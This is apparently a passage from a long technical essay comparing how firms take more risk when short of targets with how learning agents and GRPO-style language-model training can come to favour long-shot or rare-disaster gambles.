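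A third experiment presented each of 289 people with five firms in increasing degrees of trouble. Average risk-taking rose at first and then levelled off, with no clear change as the firm came close to failure. As the shortfall grew from slight to substantial, 19% of participants took steadily more risk, 8% took steadily less, 33% took more and then less, and 15% took less and then more.

Ref and colleagues consider the 33% consistent with attention moving from the target to survival. But if each person's answers for the four firms came in random order, 25% of people would show a rise and then a fall, so 33% is not far above chance. Only about 4% would show a steady rise, so the 19% is further above chance. On the last step towards failure, about 45% of the people in these four groups took more risk and 41% took less. Those who had just become more cautious tended to become bolder, and many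 who had just become bolder turned cautious. Either shifting attention or inconsistent answers could produce these reversals.

In company records, a firm's chance of entering a new foreign market rose and then fell as its shortfall grew. In industries with many competitors, the estimated chance was about 6% just below target, 9% at its peak and close to zero for the worst performers. In industries dominated by a few firms, which tend to be more profitable, it peaked at 18% and at a much larger shortfall. The experiments suggest that some managers of firms past the peak would have taken the risk if they could have afforded it, so caution may not fully explain the fall.

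### Breaking the rules

A manager who cannot reach her target honestly may overstate profits, pay a bribe or ignore a safety rule. Misconduct usually works in the short run but occasionally ruins the firm, so it resembles selling crash insurance more than taking a long shot. Suppose an agent is 100 short of its target, and misconduct has a 95% chance of closing the gap and a 5% chance of being discovered. Under the 1992 equations, the median agent takes the risk only if discovery would leave it less than about 1,200 down, whereas an agent that cared only about the average outcome would accept a loss of up to 2,000.

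Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley reported in 2007 that American companies were more likely to misstate their accounts when they had performed worse than similar firms, and when stock options made up much of the chief executive's pay. Options are a form of limited liability, because they gain value if the share price rises but can never be worth less than zero. Yuri Mishina and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2010 for large American manufacturers, which were more likely to break the law when they were doing unusually well. Success may have raised the standard these firms had to meet, or made their managers feel safe. Both studies cover only misconduct that came to light, and poor results can attract the scrutiny that exposes it.

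Firms just short of a target may be especially tempted to adjust their accounts to reach it. David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found in 1997 that American companies reported surprisingly few small losses and surprisingly many small profits. They estimated that 30–44% of firms with a small loss adjusted their accounts to show a profit. Many such adjustments are legal. Other researchers have argued that part of the pattern came from how the data were selected and scaled.

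An experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma (2004) avoids these problems. Participants made words from sets of letters and reported their own scores. People who missed a specific goal overstated their results more often than people told only to do their best, particularly if they were just short. This happened even when reaching the goal earned no money, so a goal alone can encourage cheating, at least when little is at stake. *Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) similarly proposes that a near miss frustrates firms' managers and leads them to take risks out of proportion to the gap.

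### What company records cannot show

Researchers rarely know what a firm's managers were aiming for. Audia and Greve estimated each shipbuilder's target from its past results, trying several formulas and keeping the ones that fitted best. For return on equity, the best formula gave the latest result 90% of the weight in each new target, so a firm that had a bad year would soon treat it as normal. They found no significant effect on investment in machinery when they used rivals' average performance as the target.

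Whether firms take more or less risk when they fall short of a target can depend on the target. *How aspiration and expectation shortfalls drive strategic investments* (2021), which used 19 years of data on large and medium-sized American firms, linked falling short of aspirations to more risk and falling short of expectations to less. Results can also depend on how risk is measured. Some studies measure how often a firm takes risks, and others measure how much it stakes. In *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, Hahn and Lehman (2022) used simulations and records of poker games and found that such choices lead to inconsistent conclusions.

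The usual measures of risk-taking don't show the odds a firm faced when it made a decision. A firm that builds a factory or doubles its research budget after a bad year may be making a desperate bet or fixing what went wrong. Measures based on the variability of profits also miss rare disasters. A refinery that postpones maintenance to save money can report higher and steadier profits even as the risk of an explosion grows.

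## Learning agents that keep count of their losses

The designers of a learning agent write its aim as a formula, so they can calculate whether it should gamble when it is behind. Researchers who study firms have to guess what the managers are aiming for.

The automated trading program in the first section should ignore its morning losses if it maximizes expected return, but not if it is rewarded only for ending the day without a loss. In the second case, the best action at noon depends on the day's return so far. The market may look identical after a good morning and a bad one, so a policy that observes only the market would act the same way after both and fail to choose the best action after at least one of them.

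### Adding the running total to the state

The remedy is to include the running total in what the agent observes. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea back to at least 1977. Bäuerle and Ott proved in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011) that for one such aim, average value-at-risk, the agent needs nothing else from its past. It starts with a threshold, subtracts each cost as it arises, and can choose the best action from the remainder and its current situation.

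Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, extended the method to many other aims. They call the running total the agent's "stock". If designers start the stock at minus the target, it always shows how far the agent is from that target. With a target of 10 and 2 collected so far, the stock is −8. (If later rewards count for less, the stock also has to be rescaled at every step.)

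The reference point then becomes an input that designers can change without retraining the agent. In a small grid world, Ávila Pires and colleagues gave the same trained programs targets for total return ranging from −8 to 7 by changing only the starting stock. The average returns were within about 0.15 of each target.

An agent can respond to its losses only if it can see its running total or work it out from its memory or from a score on the screen. An agent that sees the total may still not respond to it. For example, a program that maximizes expected return should ignore its balance.

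Designers can also give an agent one of these aims unintentionally. Ávila Pires and colleagues showed that many of these aims are equivalent to maximizing an ordinary reward. After each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the change in some function of its running total, and over an episode these rewards add up to the function's final value minus its starting value. A bonus for crossing a sales target is a reward of this kind. An agent that maximizes expected reward will gamble for the bonus, even though its training method has nothing to do with risk.

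### One choice under eight objectives

Suppose an agent has a target of 10, has collected 2 and has one step left. It can take a safe 5 and finish on 7, or take a long shot with a 5% chance of gaining 10 and a 95% chance of losing 20, and finish on 12 or −18. The long shot loses 18.5 on average.

The last column of the table replaces the long shot with a gamble that has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of a large loss. It shows how large that loss can be before the agent prefers the safe 5.

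| Objective | Safe 5 | Long shot | Choice | Largest 1% loss it would risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected total | 7 | −16.5 | Safe | 490 |
| Highest chance of reaching 10 | 0% | 5% | Long shot | Any |
| Largest average excess over 10 | 0 | 0.1 | Long shot | Any |
| Smallest average shortfall below 10 | 3 | 26.6 | Safe | 292 |
| Smallest average squared distance from 10 | 9 | 745 | Safe | 14 |
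| Smallest average of e^(−0.1 × reward) | 0.61 | 7.04 | Safe | 32 |
| Smallest average square root of the shortfall | 1.7 | 5.0 | Safe | About 30,000 |
| Highest prospect-theory value, with 10 as the reference point | −5.9 | −36 | Safe | 148 |

An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the target takes the long shot because the safe reward of 5 is not enough to get there, as in bold play at roulette. If it had already collected 5, the safe option would reach the target and it would refuse the gamble. The agent ignores the size of a failure, so it will also risk a loss of any size for a 99% chance of success. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) solves problems of this type by including the amount still needed in the state and scoring only which side of the target the agent finishes on.

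The agent in the third row maximizes its average excess over the target. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this to maximize the average of an agent's best outcomes, such as the top 10%. They intend it for finding new algorithms or making other discoveries, which is sensible because one exceptional result is very valuable and the failures can be discarded. Being able to discard failures is a form of limited liability, and the same objective would be dangerous if someone had to bear their consequences.

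In their test, the program crossed a grid in three moves. The safest route gave a reward of 1 at each move, for a total of 3. The riskiest gave 1.5 or nothing at each move with equal chances, so it had a one-in-eight chance of totalling 4.5 but averaged only 2.25. A strongly risk-seeking program began on the risky route. If the first move gave nothing, 4.5 was no longer possible, so every action scored zero and the program chose at random. It finished with nothing about 3% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it had stayed on the risky route. So an agent of this kind gambles while the target is still barely reachable, but once the target is out of reach, it has no reason either to gamble or to avoid a disaster.

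### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10% of days. Brigo and Armstrong found that a limit on this average may not restrain a trader. But an agent whose objective is this average behaves quite differently.

Bäuerle and Ott showed that maximizing it comes down to choosing the right threshold at the start and then minimizing the average shortfall below it. In their method the threshold comes out of the calculation, but it can be set at 10 here for comparison. Take a coin toss to win or lose 10:

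- With a total of −50, stopping leaves a shortfall of 60, and tossing leaves 50 or 70, which also averages 60. The agent is indifferent.
- With a total of 10, stopping leaves no shortfall, and tossing leaves an average of 5. The agent refuses.
- With a total of 50, neither choice can produce a shortfall. The agent is indifferent again.

The agent is therefore cautious near its threshold and risk-neutral far below it. It never accepts a gamble that is worse on average than a safe option unless it is so far ahead that it cannot fall short. It would refuse a coin toss that paid slightly better than fair when its total was 10, and accept the same toss after losing 60. This could look like loss chasing, but the agent would be accepting a good bet that it had been too cautious to take before.

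Being indifferent between actions when ahead is a practical weakness. In one of the grid-world tests, the trained program sometimes collected nothing because errors in its estimates led it to expect no shortfall from any action, so it chose at random.

The agent's caution also depends on what share of outcomes counts as the worst. Bäuerle and Ott gave a gambler 5 units of money and five even-money bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. If she maximizes the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, she never bets. If she maximizes the average of the worst 88%, she bets everything every time, and finishes with 160 about a third of the time and nothing otherwise.

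The agent sets its threshold at the start and then only subtracts whatever it has collected since. If it instead recalculated its worst 10% of outcomes after each loss, it would get a lower threshold and become cautious again. As with people, whether it takes more risks after a loss depends largely on whether its reference point moves.

### Mean-variance control

Many investors want a chosen average return with as little variance as possible. In *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Wang and Zhou (2019) trained a program on a standard reformulation of this problem, which is to minimize the average squared distance between final wealth and a fixed number w, set somewhat above the desired average. Keeping w fixed whatever happens is called "precommitted" control.

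The best stake is easy to find. Let g be the gap between current wealth and w, u the stake, and R the return per unit staked, with average m and average square q. The agent minimizes

average of (g − uR)² = g² − 2gum + u²q

which is smallest when u = g × m/q. The stake is proportional to the gap, so it rises after every loss. With an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, m is 0.2 and q is 1, so the agent stakes a fifth of the gap. If it starts 10 below w, it stakes 2. After one loss it stakes 2.4, and after ten losses in a row 12.4, by which time it has lost 52.

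The agent raises its stakes as its losses mount, but more slowly than by doubling. If the bet were fair or worse, m would be zero or negative and the agent would stake nothing, even to recover its losses. Its aversion to large misses also makes it the most cautious agent in the table about rare disasters. It would be dangerous mainly if it were wrong about the odds, since it would keep raising its stakes on a losing bet. *Large scale continuous-time mean-variance portfolio allocation via reinforcement learning* (2019) notes that the underlying problem is time-inconsistent, which means that an investor who solved it again after a loss would choose a different plan.

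### Exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility ignores its past losses for a simple algebraic reason:

e^(−k × (past + future)) = e^(−k × past) × e^(−k × future)

The first factor multiplies the score of every available action equally, so it cannot change which one is best. The agent is as cautious at −1,000 as at 1,000, and it doesn't need to know the running total. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and agents can be trained to have it. The standard training method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the end. According to Ávila Pires and colleagues, when there is no discounting, exponential utility and plain expected return are the only expected utilities it can optimize without the running total.

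Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, complicates this. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, showed that past losses still don't affect the agent's choices, but that the agent now has to keep track of time. A loss of 10 counts for less late in the episode than at the start, so the agent grows less cautious with time. If rewards lose 5% of their weight per step, its aversion to a given gamble halves in about 14 steps, whether it has been winning or losing.

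Reversing the sign of k makes the agent seek risk, though not because it is behind. Bäuerle and Rieder worked out when such a gambler stakes all her money on a single even-money bet. With a k of 0.1 and 10 in hand, she bets everything if her chance of winning is above 27%. With only 1 in hand, she needs a chance of about 48%, close to fair odds. Losing money makes her more careful because she is attracted to large stakes and can no longer afford them.

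### Convex losses and prospect theory

An agent that minimizes the average square root of its shortfall has a value curve that is convex for losses, as in prospect theory. If it is going to finish 3 short, it prefers a coin toss between finishing level and finishing 6 short, because the toss averages 1.2 (half the square root of 6) and the sure shortfall scores 1.7 (the square root of 3). It still refuses the long shot in the table because the bet is too unfavorable. To accept it, the agent would need an exponent below about 0.023 instead of the square root's 0.5. An exponent of zero would count only whether the agent fell short at all, which is the same as maximizing the chance of reaching the target, so the threshold objective is the most extreme form of a convex loss curve.

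However, the table's last column shows that with the square root, the agent accepts a 1% chance of losing 30,000 to avoid finishing 3 short.

Some researchers train agents directly on prospect theory. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a training method for objectives that combine a reference point, a bent value curve and probability weighting. With the median parameters from 1992 and a reference point of 10, such an agent refuses the long shot. It would accept if failure yielded at least 4.2 instead of −20, although that gamble could still be slightly worse on average than the safe 5. The designers have to supply the reference point, and if they set it at 0, the agent is already ahead and values both choices differently.

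### Agents that receive a request

Some learning agents choose actions by prediction rather than by maximizing anything. Lili Chen and colleagues introduced one such agent, the decision transformer, in 2021. It uses the kind of neural network that underlies most language models. From recorded episodes, it learns to predict the next action given the situation and the total reward the episode went on to collect. To use it, an operator requests a high total reward, and the program takes the action it predicts would come next in an episode that went on to collect that amount.

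After each step, the program reduces the request by the reward it just received. If the operator requests 12 and the first step brings 2, the remaining request is 10. If it brings a loss of 8 instead, the remaining request rises to 20. So the program keeps count of its losses, and the original request acts as a reference point that never adapts.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote down what such a program does if it has unlimited data and learns perfectly:

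chance of choosing an action = (how often the records contain it) × (chance that it leads to the requested return) ÷ (overall chance of that return)

Suppose the records contain the safe 5 and the long shot equally often. The operator requested 12 and the program has collected 2, so it needs another 10. The safe action never yields 10, and the long shot yields it 5% of the time. The formula gives 0.5 × 0 ÷ 0.025 = 0 for the safe action and 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.025 = 1 for the long shot. The program takes the long shot every time and loses 18.5 on average. If it had been luckier and collected 7, it would need another 5 and would choose the safe action every time.

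The agent is gambling for resurrection, although it has no value function for losses and no liability that could be limited. It gambles because of a mistake about cause. Every recorded episode that gained 10 at this point contains the long shot, because the failed attempts had a different return and so are left out of the comparison. The newspaper reader who hears only about certain traders makes a similar mistake.

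Asking for less would solve the problem in this example, but not in every case. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a good action that usually pays 1 and a bad one that usually pays nothing. Suppose the good action pays 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, but the bad one appears nine times as often in the records. A program asked for 1 then chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, when always choosing the good action would earn 0.9. It earns even less if asked for 0.

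They also proved that the method finds the best policy if the same action always has the same result, the operator requests the best return available, and the records contain that return. Their experiments with neural networks used only tasks without chance, and the programs failed mainly because good episodes were too rare in the data.

### Experiments with luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested decision transformers on three tasks that involve chance. In the simplest, the program chooses once between a guaranteed reward of 1 and two gambles that both lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 about half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the recorded episodes that earned 1 contain this gamble, so a program asked for 1 can be expected to take it a third of the time and earn −0.17 on average. Of all the requests tried, the best gave the trained programs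 an average of −0.02. A conventional method that estimates the expected future reward of each action earned the full 1.

The second task was Connect Four against an opponent with an exploitable flaw, and the third was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, with a reward of 1 for building a particular tile. In 2048, the decision transformer succeeded 57% of the time at best, compared with 70% for the conventional method. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not help. The Connect Four result is harder to interpret because the decision transformer's average is no more than 0.2 in the paper's text but 0.8 in its summary of results.

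These experiments are good evidence that such programs confuse luck with skill, but not that they gamble more after losing. The first task consists of a single decision, and the two games give a reward only at the end, so the remaining request never changes during play. The claim that the programs gamble more after losing rests instead on the subtraction rule and the formula, and it may fail after very large losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that too high a request can take the program outside its data, where the formula does not apply and the network's behaviour is hard to predict.

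Worryingly, the same formula implies that a program can risk a rare catastrophe even when it isn't behind. Suppose one action always yields 10, another yields 10 with a 99% chance and otherwise causes a disaster, and the records contain both equally often. A program asked for 10 will choose the dangerous action 49.7% of the time, however bad the disaster is. The agent in the table that maximizes its chance of reaching the target also ignores the size of a disaster, but it would choose the action that always works.

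### Later repairs

Paster and colleagues proposed a fix called ESPER. It groups the recorded episodes by what the agent did, regardless of luck, and labels each episode with its group's average return. In the one-step example, every long shot would be labeled −18.5, even the successful ones, so requesting a return of 5 would produce the safe action, and requesting a high return would not produce the gamble. ESPER earned the full 1 in the gambling task and succeeded 81% of the time in 2048. It has to learn a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be unstable.

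*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes methods in which a second network, rather than the designer, sets the request by predicting a suitable one from the current situation. This should weaken the link with past losses, because the request no longer has to make up for them. It removes the confusion about luck only if the network predicts an average return. If the network is trained to predict the best return on record, meeting the request would still take good luck.

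The original rule remains in use. *OnDeFog* (2026), which adapts decision transformers to handle missing observations, describes the request as the target minus the rewards collected so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists preferring risky gambles to a safe optimum as a failure that unlimited data would not fix.

Researchers also use the method for agents that must respect safety limits. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an operator can request values for several quantities at once, and harm could be one of them. Where chance plays a part, requesting zero harm is not enough by itself, because an episode in which a dangerous action happened to hurt nobody also matches the request.

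## Whether reward baselines act as reference points

The decision transformer compares its results with a target while it is working. In many other learning agents, the comparison happens only during training, when the algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward and so sorts results into better and worse than expected. The baseline looks like a reference point, and if it worked like one, nearly every language model trained by reinforcement learning would be a reference-dependent agent.

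### Why the baseline cancels out

A policy-gradient method makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. With a baseline, the method uses the reward minus the baseline, so an action followed by a reward below the baseline becomes less likely.

Suppose an agent chooses action A 60% of the time and action B 40%, and A gives a reward of 5 while B gives 3. In the standard set-up, each choice of A moves the agent towards A by 0.4 × (reward − baseline), and each choice of B moves it away from A by 0.6 × (reward − baseline). The table shows these amounts multiplied by how often each action occurs.

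| Baseline | Average push towards A from choosing A | Average push towards A from choosing B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | −0.72 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 100 | −22.80 | 23.28 | 0.48 |

With a baseline of 100, every result counts as a terrible disappointment, yet the agent moves towards A at the same average rate. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so whatever makes one more likely makes the others less likely, and the baseline's effects cancel:

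average of baseline × (change in log probability) = baseline × (change in total probability) = 0

The baseline may depend on the agent's situation, but not on the action it chose. The total would also stay at 0.48 if A were a gamble that paid 5 on average, so the baseline doesn't make the agent seek or avoid risk. Prospect theory's value curve bends at the reference point, but here the curve is a straight line, so outcomes below the baseline are weighted the same as those above it.

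### What a baseline does change

The baseline cancels out on average, but training uses a limited number of random samples. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the baseline can determine which policy the agent ends up with.

In their simplest test, one action always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. With a baseline of −1, both results count as positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it tries. An agent that happens to try the worse action a few times may keep choosing it for good. Out of 100 runs, 5, 14 or 22 ended on the worse action, depending on the learning step size. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, because trying the worse action would then make the agent less likely to choose it again.

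Researchers usually justify baselines by saying that they reduce random variation in the updates. Chung and colleagues tested whether baselines also affect which action an agent settles on, using three actions that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, equally far above and below the level that minimizes variation, so both produced the same variation. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower one settled on the action that paid 0.7. In a larger test, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach the best of three goals. With a low enough baseline, it got stuck on a policy that reached none of them in time.

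These results depend partly on the training method, natural policy gradient, a variant that makes bigger changes after rarely chosen actions. With ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved that the agent in the two-action test eventually finds the better action, though it can get stuck for a long time first. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) concluded that the usual baseline helps the natural variant by making updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variation.

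A low baseline therefore makes an agent settle early, while a high one keeps it trying alternatives, a little like a firm that searches for new ideas when it is below its target. But the baseline affects how well the agent learns to maximize its average reward, and doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer a bad bet.

### Subtracting a constant at every step

But adding or subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can change the agent's best policy if the agent can affect how many steps there are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes an agent that loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal, where the episode ends. Its best policy is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. If designers add 2 to every step's reward, the agent gains 1 per step and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. If every episode had the same length, the constant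 would add the same amount to every policy's total and would not change which policy is best.

Such a constant can make a bad gamble worthwhile. Suppose an agent can take a safe route that reaches a goal worth 20 in ten steps, or try a one-step shortcut with an even chance of reaching the goal or falling. A fall gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode. The safe route is worth 20 and the shortcut is worth 0 on average. If the designers subtract 3 at every step, the safe route is worth −10 and the shortcut −3, so the agent takes the shortcut. Like the agent in steady decline that gambled at the brink of ruin, it gambles because each further step brings a penalty, and its earlier losses don't affect the choice.

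Designers can introduce a constant of this kind by accident. *Models of human preference* points out that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change people's answers when they compare clips of equal length, so a program that learns a reward from those answers cannot recover the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) found a related problem in programs that learn how good each action is relative to the best one and use that number as a reward. An arbitrary constant can again determine whether ending the episode is desirable.

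The effect also appears in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) trained agents to copy demonstrations. When all rewards were positive, the agents failed to learn the task and made every episode last until the time limit. When all rewards were negative, agents in settings with several possible endings tended to end episodes early without completing the task.

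### Rewards relative to aspirations and expectations

Some researchers build a reference level into the reward on purpose. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expected value of the action) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration level)

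The agents searched a small grid for food while avoiding poison. Over 2,500 steps, an agent rewarded only for exceeding its aspiration level collected 2,097 units of food reward on average, compared with 1,322 for a standard agent. When the food moved from time to time, an agent that used both aspirations and expectations collected 2,846, while the standard agent collected 840.

The aspiration level helped because it made the agent explore. Each agent initially valued every square at zero. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 counted an empty square as −0.9, so it preferred squares it had not yet visited. But in a larger grid, where eating sent the agent back to an empty starting area, a high aspiration level made the agent value that area so negatively that it took long detours around the food. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life largely solved the problem.

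The fixed aspiration level is only a constant subtracted from the reward at every step. Because the agents in these grids acted for a fixed number of steps, subtracting it changed how they learned but not which policy was best. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) similarly found that shifting every reward by a constant can help an agent find a good policy faster without changing what that policy is.

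The expectation term changes the objective. In the learning rule that Dubey and colleagues used, subtracting an action's expected value is equivalent to dividing everything the agent expects from that action by 1 + w₂ at every step. If w₂ is 1 and the normal discount is 1% per step, a reward one step away counts only about half as much as an immediate one. The agent becomes short-sighted, but it still judges gambles by their average payoff.

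Measuring reward against past reward can distort the objective far more. Suppose designers reward a trading program each day with that day's profit minus the previous day's. Over a month, these rewards add up to the last day's profit minus the profit on the day before the month began. The program's best policy is therefore to maximize profit on the last day, even at the expense of profit on every earlier day of the month.

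### Group-relative policy optimization

Many developers train language models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker or another model gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
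4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. It makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far the model can change at once.

If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 each, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

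In the third step, the group's average includes the answer's own reward. This doesn't change the direction of the average update, though it may seem to break the rule about baselines. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group's average is the same as subtracting the average of the other answers' rewards and then shrinking the result by a fixed proportion, which is one eighth in a group of eight.

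*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) objects that the group's average is misleading on hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer and provide no training signal. In the remaining groups, the average success rate is about 15%, so the baseline is about three times the model's true success rate. The objection is right about those groups, but the update averaged over all groups is still in the correct direction.

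The baseline can still affect what training achieves, as it did in the tests by Chung and colleagues. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) trained a model on groups of four answers without the fourth step, and the model gained only 2.9 percentage points in 200 training steps. The result was 45.4 points higher when every correct answer scored +1 and every wrong one −1, which amounts to a fixed baseline of one half. The fixed scores also made the average update larger, which may explain part of the gap. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to about four points. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that such choices made little difference to a small model after 80 steps.

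The group average does change the objective if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as when developers reward variety. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that GRPO then credits an answer for lowering the other answers' rewards. They trained a model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, with groups of two. This competition made the model collapse onto the majority answer rather than a long shot, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they credited each answer with its effect on the whole group, the error fell to 0.08.

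### Dividing by the spread

The fourth step, dividing by the standard deviation, has a larger effect. Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that it gives extra weight to questions a model nearly always gets right or wrong, because rewards vary little among the answers to such a question. They proposed a version called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. Bay and Yearick calculated that on 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises the share of training devoted to these questions from 13.9% to 24.7%.

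For rewards that are simply pass or fail, Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the model is then maximizing. An update without the division raises the success rate p, averaged over questions. The division multiplies each question's update by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of

2 × arcsin(√p)

so in large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of this curve instead. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the curve turns a success rate of 1% into 0.064, 50% into 0.5 and 90% into 0.795. Suppose a change in the model raises its success rate on one question from 1% to 5% but lowers it on another from 50% to 45%. The average success rate falls from 25.5% to 25%, but the average of the curve rises from 0.28 to 0.31, so GRPO favours the change.

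The curve closely resembles the probability weighting in prospect theory, but it sets how much each question counts in training, not how the model weighs the possible outcomes of a gamble. As Davis and Recht note, the best policy on any one question is to maximize the chance of success, whichever rising curve the algorithm uses. If a pass-or-fail reward makes a model take long shots, the cause is the threshold in the reward rather than the division.

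### A gamble that usually wins

When rewards can take more than two values, the division can reverse the model's choice. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 1.1 with 95% probability and -100 otherwise. B's average reward is -3.955, so a model that maximizes its average reward should always choose A.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in groups of two, the division always gives the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. When one answer chooses A and the other B, B wins 95% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Two As tie, so their advantages are zero, and when two Bs differ, their updates cancel on average. Training therefore moves the model towards B, and would do so even if the rare loss were a million.

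Without the division, B's average advantage over A would be −2.48 and the model would learn to avoid it.

The same rule suppresses a rare jackpot. The table adds an action C, which usually pays slightly less than A but occasionally pays 100. The last column shows the choice of the median agent from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, starting from a reference point of zero.

| Action | Usual result (95%) | Rare result (5%) | Average | Average advantage over A in groups of two | Median agent in prospect theory |
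|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.1 | −100 | −3.955 | +0.9 | Prefers A |
| C | 0.9 | 100 | 5.855 | −0.9 | Prefers C |

Training in pairs thus produces the opposite of prospect theory in both cases. Prospect theory's median agent treats a 5% chance of a loss as if it were 11%, and a 5% chance of a gain as if it were 13%. GRPO weights the rare result by its true frequency but not by its size. The trained agent therefore behaves more like the students who learned the odds by pressing buttons and accepted small chances of a large loss, though for a different reason.

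Larger groups restore some of the lost information, because a result that stands out from many others gets an advantage further from zero. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the answers succeed. A lone disaster among 16 answers has an advantage of −3.87. The next table shows the average push towards B from each group, if the model currently chooses A and B equally often.

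| Answers in the group | Average push towards B |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.23 |
| 8 | +0.35 |
| 16 | +0.28 |
| 32 | +0.16 |
| 64 | +0.03 |
| 128 | −0.05 |

At the usual group sizes of 8 and 16, training favours the dangerous action, B, even more strongly than it does with pairs. It discourages B only when groups contain nearly 80 answers. If the disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance and a penalty of a million, groups would need more than 7,000 answers. Rarely choosing B doesn't protect the model either, because a single B in a group of As scores higher than all of them 95% of the time.

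Vojnovic and Yun showed that in the limit of very large groups, the division only rescales the average reward for each prompt, so A wins. *SocialRL* (2026) gives the remaining error as roughly proportional to one over the group size, but for rare disasters that error can outweigh everything else at any practical group size.

Other researchers have found the same weakness. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a three-action example in which dividing by the spread in groups of two changes the direction of the average update. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) cites a result by Che and colleagues that normalization can remove the effect of the size of a penalty for errors, which could affect when a model guesses instead of declining to answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce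 nearly the same advantages as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test with graded rewards, a model improved faster without the division.

### Methods named after prospect theory

A few training methods explicitly borrow from prospect theory. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model on outputs that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. *SLIME* (2026) describes the method as having a reference point and separate weights for good and bad outputs. *Humanline* (2025) argues that most common training methods, including GRPO, also contain a prospect-theoretic model of utility.

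But these value functions measure how much more likely the model has become to produce an output than it was before training. A gain or loss in this sense has nothing to do with money or points, so the method gives no direct reason to expect a trained model to gamble over losses.

*MDP-GRPO* (2026) comes closer to a true reference point, because it changes the advantages themselves so that a negative one counts for more than an equal positive one. Suppose the baseline is 4, and a model can take a certain 4 or toss a coin for 8 or nothing. With ordinary advantages, both choices average zero. If negative advantages counted 2.25 times as much, the toss would average −2.5 and the model would learn to refuse it. The baseline would then change the model's attitude to risk by making it more cautious.

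### Can training leave a habit of chasing losses?

A deployed model has no group of rival answers and no baseline. Whatever effect these had is already in its policy.

GRPO gives no special weight to a loss that happened before the episode began. If the account in a prompt is already $10 million down, every answer in the group starts from the same loss. Subtracting $10 million from every reward doesn't change the differences between the rewards or their spread, so each answer's advantage stays the same.

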